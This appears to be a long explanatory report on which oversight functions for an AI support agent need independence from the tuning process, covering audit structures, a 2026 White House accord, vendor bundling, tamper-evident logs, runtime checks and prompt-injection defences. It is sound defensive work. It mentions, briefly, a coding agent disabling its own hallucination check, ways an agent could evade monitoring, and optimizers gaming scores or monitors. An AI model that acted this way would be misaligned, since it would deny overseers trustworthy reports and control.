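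Shutdown systems also have a simpler task. A pressure limit is a number, and engineers can usually define a safe state for a reactor in advance. Deciding whether a refund was justified may require judgment, and stopping a support agent halfway through a customer's request can also cause harm. A company can copy the shutdown model most closely with conventional rules like the refund limit.

Delay is less of an obstacle when software does the checking. A change advisory board may meet once a week, but a separate program could test a proposed prompt within minutes. An automated check outside the tuner's control would therefore avoid much of the delay that DORA attributes to outside approval. It would still need someone with the authority to reject the change, since the factories in Gujarat that polluted less were responding to the threat of having their power cut off.

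## How do AI companies, tool vendors and regulators divide the work now?

As of December 2026, AI developers mostly check their own systems and choose their own outside evaluators. Few laws specify how independent the internal checkers or outside evaluators must be. Recent commitments assign more of the checking to named people and mostly follow a corporate risk management scheme called the *three lines model*.

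### Three lines and a board

The first line is the people who build and run a company's products and manage the risks those products create. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line and also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors instead of management. Outside auditors and regulators may add their own checks.

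Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI developers. Research leads and product managers would form the first line. The second would include a chief risk officer, accountable for the risk management process, and a chief compliance or legal officer, responsible for legal and compliance support. A head of internal audit would run the third line and report to the board's audit committee. Most members of that committee work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues they need an independent ally inside the company.

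In the invented company, the tuner and its engineers belong to the first line. The monitor probably does too, because the first line manages the risks of its own products. The three lines model therefore lets one team tune the agent and run its monitor, which is a combined arrangement. Independent checks come later, from a risk officer who might question a higher alarm threshold and an internal auditor who might examine whether the risk officer's questions ever change a decision.

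Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) reserves the term "internal audit function" for a unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. A safety team that reviews models but reports to the head of research doesn't qualify. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture even a unit that meets this definition, and that audits slow the company down.

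Critics of the model, whose arguments Schuett reviewed in 2022, point to weaknesses in every line. Companies have often rewarded the first line more for profit than for safety. Second-line staff may lack the expertise to challenge engineers, and may not realize that they see only what the engineers show them. If the invented company's tuning team picks the charts for the risk officer's monthly report, a cut in the review share might never appear there. Internal auditors in other industries sometimes arrive too late or side with management. When several groups share responsibility, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem.

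The model is widely used but poorly tested. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, but one of the studies surveyed just 37 audit heads and measured how much managers thought risk had fallen. Schuett suggested that good evidence is scarce partly because researchers can't run randomized trials on how organizations are structured, although the Gujarat trial shows that they sometimes can, at least on how outside auditors are chosen and paid.

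An AI developer that wants an internal audit function has to decide what it should examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three options:

- **The model:** whether tests of its behavior and abilities are sound. These audits give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest.
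- **The surrounding systems:** whether logging, monitoring and access controls work in live use. These change more slowly, and auditors can use ordinary computer-security skills.
- **Governance:** who can block a release, and whether warnings reach them. These audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but don't directly test the technology.

According to the paper, major model releases come roughly 110 days apart, so a developer that audited once a year would make about three releases between audits. An annual audit makes more sense for questions like who may change an alarm threshold.

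Employees know the company better than outsiders and pose less risk of leaks, but outsiders are more clearly independent. Gomez and colleagues favor a mix, in which an internal audit chief brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

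Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord on its "four layers of controls and audits". The accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to the deadlines Stan reported.

| Layer | What each company commits to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
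| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, receive their reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet and review compliance by January 31, 2027 |

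These layers resemble the three lines and a board, except that the internal team in the second layer must both check the controls and ensure that someone repairs any problems. This gives the team a reason to record repairs as complete. The three lines model avoids this by giving the final internal check to auditors who aren't responsible for the repairs.

The accord's layers also don't require a developer to separate tuning from monitoring. A developer could let the team that trains its models set the alarm thresholds and still comply, as long as the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee then review the controls.

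The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, though an auditor normally compares a company with criteria set in advance. If an auditor helps write those standards, it will later be judging its own work. Stan also points out that no deadline applies to finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline with a signed contract, even if the auditor never reports its findings.

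Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, an audit firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The firm's objectivity would be even more doubtful if it had helped design the controls.

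Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules about who qualifies. The article discloses this interest, but the objection is sound. However, the remedies Desai proposes, including minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work, would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat certified its auditors before the reform, but they passed many plants that broke the limits. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an outside auditor that the developer pays scores 2 out of 3 for control, and the accord doesn't require a higher score.

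### What companies promised before the accord

Many developers had not promised even this much a year earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria drawn from AI and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

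Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on this measure, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal audit.

The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 75%. This 55-percentage-point gap was the largest in any area of the assessment, so most companies could have improved their governance by adopting practices a competitor already used.

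These scores measure written promises. A company may have an auditor it doesn't mention in its safety document, or may promise an audit and never carry it out. Schuett noted in 2022 that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, appeared to have internal audit functions, though these often neglected the wider social risks of AI. A score of zero may mean that a company has auditors but hasn't given them a stated role in AI safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grading involved judgment and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

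Written promises matter more now that some have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish these documents and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own document. The state could therefore fine a developer that promises an internal audit in its document and then skips it. But a developer that never promised an audit doesn't violate its document by skipping one, so the law could also discourage specific promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

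### What laws and standards require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who should check whom. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. It separates duties within senior management by barring the executive who monitors how the company manages severe risks from also running the activities that could create them, such as research or product development.

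Commitment 8 of the code also requires developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company's risk management is adequate. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code lets each company decide whether employees or outsiders provide this assurance. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators to test the models themselves, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or when a company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

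NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and applies to any organization that builds or uses AI. It recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. An accompanying playbook suggested the three lines model or something similar, but Schuett noted that the draft version didn't explain how to put the model into practice.

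US bank regulators have described in more detail what makes a checker independent. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models banks use for purposes such as approving loans. Under the guidance, the people who validated a model generally should not have built or used it, and should have no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party critically reviewed their work. The regulators considered separate reporting lines helpful, but judged independence mainly by what validators did, including whether their objections led to changes.

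Suppose an engineer from another department reviews the invented company's monitor. The engineer didn't help build the agent but will receive a bonus if it saves money. This review would fit NIST's recommendation, because the engineer wasn't a front-line developer, but not the 2011 bank guidance, because the engineer benefits if the monitor passes. The EU code wouldn't apply, since the company uses models but doesn't develop them.

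In April 2026, the bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that still calls for validation and critical challenge but leaves more to each bank's judgment. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it covers a bank's loan-scoring formula but not a customer-support agent like the invented company's. Banks must still manage such an agent's risks under their general obligations, but they no longer have specific guidance on who should validate it.

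Congress is considering stricter rules for developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government evaluators. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

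### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

For now, developers usually invite their own outside evaluators. Gomez and colleagues list three that developers have used: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Irregular, which tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The researchers found little evidence that outside checks covered a company's governance, internal controls or compliance with its own safety document. Developers also buy standard security certifications, but these cover only specific technical claims.

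Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, Irregular is a business, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run on public money. Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records, and may want to be invited back.

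The line between internal and external auditors is unclear. In a 2023 article, Schuett treats METR as an external auditor but notes that METR doesn't consider itself an auditor. Schuett also cites researchers who would count an evaluator as internal if it has a contract with the company it evaluates. Whether an organization is an auditor or an evaluator hardly matters under the White House accord, which lets a company use either.

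The market for these audits is also very small. Only six companies signed the accord, so an audit firm that works for two of them would lose half of this business if one dropped the firm over its findings. In Gujarat, an honest auditor who lost one plant as a client could approach hundreds of others.

Outside evaluators can still find serious problems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found reinforcement learning runs that were not monitored. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

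Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them, which became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company called a breach of trust. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

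The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public accounts don't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what employees tell outsiders, since an evaluator doesn't need every trade secret. But if employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they may tell an evaluator less than company policy allows. Schuett suggested in 2023 that internal audit could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. That would give employees someone to approach who doesn't report to the managers they are worried about.

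### One vendor for tuning and testing

Companies that use AI models but don't develop them usually buy their testing tools. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Users write test cases, run different prompts and models on them, and compare the scores. The software can also generate attacks, such as messages designed to make an agent reveal private data.

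OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's testing into Frontier, its platform for companies to build and run agents, and said it expected to keep developing the free open-source version. A Frontier customer could then get the model, the tools for improving an agent and the tests for judging it from one vendor. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which customers can also use to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' when deciding which to buy.

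Other vendors connect tuning and testing even more directly. Agent Bricks, from the data company Databricks, generates tests and AI judges for a customer's task, then looks for the version of the agent that scores best on them. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, has an assistant called Loop that can revise an agent's prompts, the test cases and the scoring rules. Users can review its changes, but an assistant that can edit both the prompts and the scoring rules could raise a score by changing either one. *MAS-Guard* and *AutoTuneBench* do not give their optimizers that access.

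The best argument for a bundled product is that more companies will test their agents. A developer who can run 200 attacks by clicking a button is more likely to run them than one who has to choose a second vendor, get its contract approved and send it the agent's records. Bundling also makes it easier to trace a failure to the prompt that caused it, and to keep the failed case as a test for the next version.

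Less thorough testing could find more faults overall if more companies use it. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent with ten serious faults. If testing requires a separate product, 300 companies buy one, and it finds eight faults at each, or 2,400 in total. If testing comes with the platform, 800 companies use it, and it finds six faults at each, or 4,800 in total.

| | Companies that test | Faults found at each | Total faults found |
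|---|---|---|---|
| Separate product | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Bundled product | 800 | 6 | 4,800 |

The bundle finds twice as many faults overall, but a company that would have bought the separate product anyway finds two fewer faults if it switches to the bundle. Bundling may therefore help careless customers while weakening checks at careful ones, which may include the companies with the most dangerous agents.

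The usual arguments against bundling concern bad incentives, contaminated tests and shared blind spots. The incentive problem is that a vendor has a commercial reason to provide tests that its own models pass.

A vendor that trains models could also contaminate the tests for all its customers at once. If OpenAI trained a model on the attacks that Promptfoo generates, the model might resist those attacks better than unfamiliar ones, and every customer's results would look too good. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this. Separate ownership would not prevent this, because much of Promptfoo's code is public and any developer can train on the attacks it generates.

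A separate auditor may not test often. Desai describes a new joint offering from a US accountants' association and the AI certification company AIUC. It combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. If the invented company's tuner changed the agent every night, about 90 new versions would go live between rounds of tests. A bundled product could test each version before release.

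No published study appears to compare the results of bundled and separate products. Vendors can count how many tests their customers run, but not how many faults the tests miss. A researcher could estimate the number missed by planting the same known faults in agents on both kinds of platform and counting how many the customers find.

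## Which oversight functions need structural independence?

A company that uses one vendor or team for both tuning and testing can still keep some oversight functions out of the optimizer's control. Separating every function would be slow and expensive, and some would gain nothing from it, so the company needs a way to choose which ones to separate.

### A test for each function

A function needs structural independence if people rely on it to judge or limit the agent, and at least one of these statements is true:

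1. The optimizer could raise its own score by making the function worse.
2. Tuning on the function's output would use that output up as evidence.
3. If the function failed, nothing else would reveal the failure.

Each statement calls for a different remedy. If the optimizer could gain by changing the function, the company should remove its permission to do so and judge whoever runs the function by a different score. If tuning against the function's output would make that output unreliable, the company also has to remove the optimizer's permission to read it. If failures would stay hidden, the company needs a second check that fails in different ways, such as another model, a conventional program or a person.

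For example, it is safe to tell the hypothetical tuner that reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, as long as it can't change that percentage or predict which conversations they will read. But the tuner can spoil a held-out test just by reading it.

The condition about reliance keeps the test from covering everything. For example, it excludes the agent's prompts. The tuner rewrites them to raise its score, but that is its job, and nobody uses them to check the agent. Whether the first statement is true also depends on what the score includes, and this table assumes that the score leaves out much of the harm.

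| Function | Could the tuner gain by weakening it? | Would tuning use it up? | Would failures go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log capture and retention | Yes, storage costs money and logs record failures | No | Yes, later checks depend on the logs |
| Share of traffic reviewed | Yes, review costs money | No | Yes, unreviewed conversations produce no findings |
| Alarm thresholds | Yes, fewer alarms cost less | No | Partly, the random sample includes a few missed cases |
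| Detector development | Yes, if alarms lower its score | Partly, tuning against a detector can make it less accurate | Partly, staged conversations reveal misses |
| Held-out tests | Yes, easier tests give better results | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to stop | Yes, downtime lowers the score | No | Yes, until someone needs to stop the agent |
| Incident investigation | Yes, a verdict of "expected behavior" avoids costly repairs | Partly, cases become training material | Yes |
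| Reporting | Yes, if the report affects its budget | No | Yes, readers rarely see the underlying records |

### Who may read, change and approve

The next table lists the permissions that follow from these answers. "Tuner" includes the engineers who run the program, because blocking the program would achieve little if they could make the same change by hand. The last column shows the kind of evidence supporting each allocation.

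| Function | Tuner may read | Tuner may change | Who approves changes | Separation needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log capture and retention | The agent's raw records | Nothing | Auditor | Permissions | One AI experiment |
| Share of traffic reviewed | The share and its total cost | Nothing, but may propose | Monitoring team | Permissions, objective | Economic models |
| Alarm thresholds | Total cost of false alarms | Nothing, but may propose | Monitoring team, after the auditor tests the change | Permissions, objective | Economic models, indirect AI experiments |
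| Detector development | Failures released for tuning | Nothing | Monitoring team, after the auditor tests the detector | Permissions, objective, and model if tests favor it | AI experiments |
| Held-out tests | An occasional pass or fail | Nothing | Auditor | Permissions, including reading | Statistical and AI experiments |
| Authority to stop | Whether the agent is running | May stop the agent but not restart it | Support manager | Permissions | Analogy with industrial plants |
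| Incident investigation | Finished findings | Nothing, but may submit evidence | Auditor | Context, team, and model if tests favor it | AI experiments, one real investigation |
| Reporting | The finished report | Nothing, but may add a reply | Auditor | Team, or firm if outsiders rely on the report | Field trial with human auditors |

The evidence for structural independence is strongest for held-out tests. Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing a test set can produce an apparent improvement even when the data are pure noise, and the same statistics apply when an AI agent reuses the test set.

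The only experimental evidence on logs is one case, in which Zhang and colleagues' coding agent disabled the check on its own hallucinations. That is little evidence, but removing the tuner's write access has almost no downside, so one case is enough to justify it. The tuner also shouldn't choose how long to keep records. If it deletes them after 30 days to save on storage and a customer disputes a refund after 60, nobody can investigate.

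No experiment in the earlier sections gave an optimizer control over the review share or the alarm threshold and measured what it did. The allocation of those two controls rests on economic models and on the finding by Wong and colleagues that lower thresholds helped monitors suppress reward hacking. The tuner can still propose changes, and the company could let it raise the review share without approval. But the company shouldn't let it lower the threshold without approval, because a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 1% would give reviewers 19,960 more false alarms a month, delaying review of the genuine ones.

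Detector development needs only partial separation. The invented company could use the same tuning program for the agent and the monitor, provided that a different team runs the monitor's version, scores it on detection and, as in *MAS-Guard*, prevents it from changing the scoring code. A different underlying model is worth paying for only if tests show that it catches what the first one misses, since Pavlíček and colleagues found no clear benefit from changing model families.

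Investigators need the tuning team's knowledge but, like Arslan's auditors, could be misled by the team's conclusions. They should therefore reach a provisional verdict before hearing from the team, and record why if they later change it.

When customers or regulators rely on a report, a separate internal team is not enough, because the whole company gains from a favorable one. The Gujarat trial supports using a firm that the audited company neither chooses nor pays, but it studied human auditors measuring pollution.

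### What both sides can share

The optimizer and the auditor can use the same raw telemetry (automatic records such as response times, tool calls and error messages). If neither can alter the records, sharing them saves money and avoids arguments about what happened. Developers also need detailed records to improve the agent.

Engineers and auditors can also share debugging tools. A program that replays a conversation and shows which instruction led to a refund is equally useful to both. A fault in the program could mislead both, so auditors should occasionally reconstruct a few cases from the raw records without the tool.

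The tuner can have any number of its own tests and can rewrite them whenever that helps. Tuning against these tests will make their scores unreliable as a measure of the agent, but the tests exist to guide tuning. The company only has to avoid presenting the scores as evidence that the agent is safe.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Removing the tuner's write access protects the logs only while the permissions hold. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that an attacker might eventually take over. The machine first shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. Then, for each entry, it takes four steps:

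1. It encrypts the entry with a key that it derives from the current secret key and the type of entry.
2. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.
3. It uses the secret key to compute a code that vouches for the new fingerprint.
4. It replaces the secret key with a hash of itself, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

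A hash is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An attacker who takes over after entry 5,000 gets the key for entry 5,001 and can compute the later keys, but not the key for entry 4,999, so they can't rewrite that entry convincingly. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

Because each log entry has a type, the company can share only part of the log. The trusted machine can give a reader the keys for some types and withhold the rest, and these keys don't let the reader alter an entry undetected. The company could let the tuner read tool calls and response times but not suspicion scores.

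Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls what it records from then on. The attacker can also delete old entries, and the design only ensures that the trusted machine will notice. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most companies that run AI agents have such a connection, so the invented company should send its entries straight to a server that the auditor controls. The chain of fingerprints then protects entries waiting to be sent during a network failure.

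### A simple program with the last word

Even if the tuner changes the agent every night, some limits on the agent can stay fixed. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is provably correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program sorts first, but it may only rearrange items, not add, delete or alter them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

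The *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in a 2001 article, applies this idea to machines. A complex controller normally runs the machine, but a simple, verified controller can take over. It may be impossible to check whether each command is correct, so a monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the older 747's. The new software was supposed to keep the aircraft within limits that the older design could handle.

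For the invented company, the simple controller could be a short program that blocks certain refunds and passes the customer to an employee. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such designs to language models as an open question, because the models' failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware. A support agent also lacks a safe state for some harms. The company can hold a refund for a day, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has revealed it.

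The attraction for a company with a nightly tuner is that the safety argument could still hold after every change to the agent. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which it does. The agent must be unable to bypass the check, and the fallback must be safe. The check must also limit the chance that *any* action it would permit is unsafe, not just the chance of error on a single proposal.

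The last condition matters because agents try again. If a check wrongly approves 5% of bad proposals, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k bad proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The chance that the check wrongly approves at least one attempt is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The agent needn't be trying to cheat, since rewording a refused request is normal behavior. If the check made the same error every time, retrying would add no risk, but a company can't count on that.

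The remedy is to decide which actions are permitted before reading the agent's proposal. For an $80 order, the payment software might permit any refund up to $80, to the original card, within 30 days, and only once. The agent can't change these limits by rewording its request. It can influence a language model monitor that reads its reasons for a refund, because its text affects what the monitor permits. The company can therefore leave the payment rule alone when the tuner changes the prompts, but it has to keep retesting the monitor.

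Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such check can do. Let α be the chance that it permits a bad action, β the chance that it refuses a good one, and δ how well its evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose honest and dishonest customers both report a broken lamp, and their payment records look the same, so δ is 0. A program that approves 90% of the honest claims has to approve at least 90% of the dishonest ones. If photographs raised δ to 0.5, the program would still approve at least 40% of the dishonest claims. Fixed rules work best for facts that the company's own records can settle, and a monitor or a person needs to judge the remaining cases.

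### Labels on information

Some security designs label data instead of listing permitted actions. A label shows whether data came from a trusted source, as in Biba's model, and can also show who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides untrusted text from the planner, the model that plans the agent's actions. The planner sees a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the plan depends on what the text says, the planner can query a second, isolated model that has no tools. It can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. Ordinary code checks the labels before each action.

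CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter. The model plans all the steps before the agent reads any outside data, so the data can't change the plan.

On a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. The checks also blocked legitimate work. This table compares FIDES with an unprotected agent. It compares each of the other two designs with its own results when its checks were off.

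| Design | Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES | Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL | Messaging | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| FORGE | Airline customer service | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | Retail customer service | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The FIDES results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and a model with better reasoning lost less. The CaMeL figures are more worrying because they come from four models released in 2026. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports them in a comparison with its own system, which completed 8 to 10 of the tasks with its checks on. All four models resisted every planted instruction in the standard test, even without checks. But when the researchers forced parts of their own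 system to obey the instructions, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without checks and none succeeded with them. A company that uses these labels completes fewer tasks every day in exchange for protection that matters only when the model fails to resist a planted instruction.

FORGE, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), is closest to the running example. It is a separate program that checks each action of a customer-service agent against formal rules on matters such as cancellations and refunds. The agent completed a larger share of tasks with FORGE, probably because FORGE gives the reason for blocking an action, so the agent can then choose the right one. Median running time rose by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%.

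The breadth of the rules affects task completion more than the program that enforces them does. On the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks with protective prompts alone. Adding one set of FORGE rules reduced this to 62.5%, and a broader set of label rules reduced it to 33.2%.

Telling the agent about the rules can recover some of the loss. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, using a version of FIDES that requires a person's approval for anything the rules forbid. With one model, the approvals needed across the benchmark fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed changed little, from 75.7% to 73.2%. The tuner can also know a fixed rule, such as a refund limit, because knowing the rule doesn't make it easier to break. A monitor's suspicion scores are different, because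 a tuner can use them to find wording that the monitor misjudges.

Someone other than the tuner still has to approve the rules. FORGE enforces rules even when they are badly written, and a language model that translates company policy into formal rules may leave out a clause. Exceptions need the same approval, since each one could let the tuner complete more tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that rules be relaxed only when a policy authorizes it, and that the checks keep running afterwards.

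### Passing findings back to the tuner

Withholding every finding from the tuner would keep the audit uncontaminated, but the audit wouldn't help anyone fix the agent. The company has to choose which findings to release, and when.

An organization can start by dividing cases into a tuning set and an audit set before anyone reads them. It should assign whole customers to each set instead of single conversations, because one customer may complain about the same parcel three times. Access labels can then enforce the division. In the scheme that Costa and colleagues describe, only people who may read all the sources may read anything derived from them. If the tuner and the auditor may both read the tuning set, but only the auditor may read the audit set, then only the auditor may read a chart that combines the two. Releasing it to the tuner would require a deliberate decision.

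The company could tell the tuner only whether a version passed the held-out test, not which conversations it failed. Each result reveals little, but testing 200 versions a night would produce 6,000 results a month. Submitting only each night's best version would reduce that to about 30. Thresholdout is a more rigorous way to limit these results.

The results can also leak through the company's actions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't stop an observer from inferring information from an agent's actions. Likewise, if the company withdraws a new version within an hour of every failed test, the tuner can infer the result without reading it. Making release decisions weekly, and for several reasons, would make the result harder to infer.

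Each month, the auditor could report that nine of the 500 held-out conversations failed because the agent ignored the return deadline. Engineers can act on this summary without seeing the conversations. The auditor should combine very small categories, since a category with one unusual failure practically identifies the conversation.

Every quarter, the auditor could write 500 new test conversations and give the old ones to the tuner. The new set may be harder or easier, so the score might change even if the agent hasn't. The auditor can check for this by running last quarter's version of the agent on the new set too.

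**Re-testing after a fix.** Suppose the auditor finds that the agent approves late returns when a customer mentions an illness. The auditor gives the tuner ten examples and keeps 30 others hidden. If the repaired agent still fails in 10% of such cases, it has a 35% chance of passing all of ten new cases, but only a 4% chance of passing all 30 hidden ones. The hidden cases have to vary in more than the name of the illness, or they will only test whether the agent learned one phrase.

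Serious harm takes priority over all of this. If the agent is revealing addresses, the auditor should immediately give the engineers every detail, then replace those test cases with new ones for the re-test.

The tuner's score should not include the monitor's alarms, so that tuning doesn't reward evading the monitor. The tuner can instead learn from failures that people have confirmed in the tuning set. The auditor still needs staged conversations to check whether the monitor remains accurate.

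Experiments support keeping some cases hidden and limiting how often the tuner gets results. The choices of a monthly report, a quarterly rotation and 500 conversations are judgments that each company would have to adjust.

### Splitting the invented company

The essential change is to take control of the alarm threshold and the random review share back from the tuner. The other changes remove indirect ways the tuner could still influence oversight under the original description.

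| Item | Tuner's new permission | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Propose a change | Monitoring team |
| Random review share | Propose a change | Monitoring team, while the auditor's program picks the conversations |
| Agent's prompts | Read and write, as before | Tuner, with a log entry for each change |
| Conversation and payment records | Read a copy | Auditor's server |
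| Suspicion scores and alarm log | None | Monitoring team |
| Held-out tests and list of staged conversations | None | Auditor |
| Permissions table and nightly installation script | None | IT administrator outside the tuning team |
| Agent's credentials | Revoke them, but not restore them | Support manager |

The tuner can still read conversations, including staged ones, which are not labeled as staged. The auditor should use each staged conversation only once, in case the tuner has learned from it.

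Suppose the tuner proposes the higher threshold from the original example. Reviewers would read 9,682 fewer conversations a month, saving about $19,400, but the monitor would miss 700 more bad ones. The monitoring team should therefore approve the change only if missing a bad conversation costs less than about $28.

### Cost, delay and lost context

The company spends about $43,000 a month on reading alarms and random conversations. Suppose it also writes 100 staged conversations a month at $20 each and 500 held-out ones a quarter at $12 each, and pays an auditor $2,500 a month. The split then adds $6,500 a month, or about 15%. That is modest for a company with a million conversations, but one with 50,000 would still have to pay most of it.

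Delay depends on which changes need approval. Prompt edits can go live every night after an automatic test, but threshold changes wait for human approval. If a fault raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, each day of waiting adds about 665 false alarms and $1,330 in wasted reading time. The monitoring team should be able to correct such a fault at once and have the auditor examine the change the next day.

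Separation also means the auditor knows less about how the agent works. To reduce this gap, the company could have the auditor talk regularly with the engineers and rotate some engineers through the audit team, using history-based separation to keep them from reviewing versions they worked on.

A small business may not have enough people for any of this. A shop with one engineer might handle 5,000 conversations a month, ten of them bad. A random 1% sample of 50 conversations would usually contain no bad ones. The shop would learn more from 20 staged conversations, which the owner or a support worker could write. The monitor should catch about 16 of them. If it catches only nine, someone should check whether the threshold has changed.

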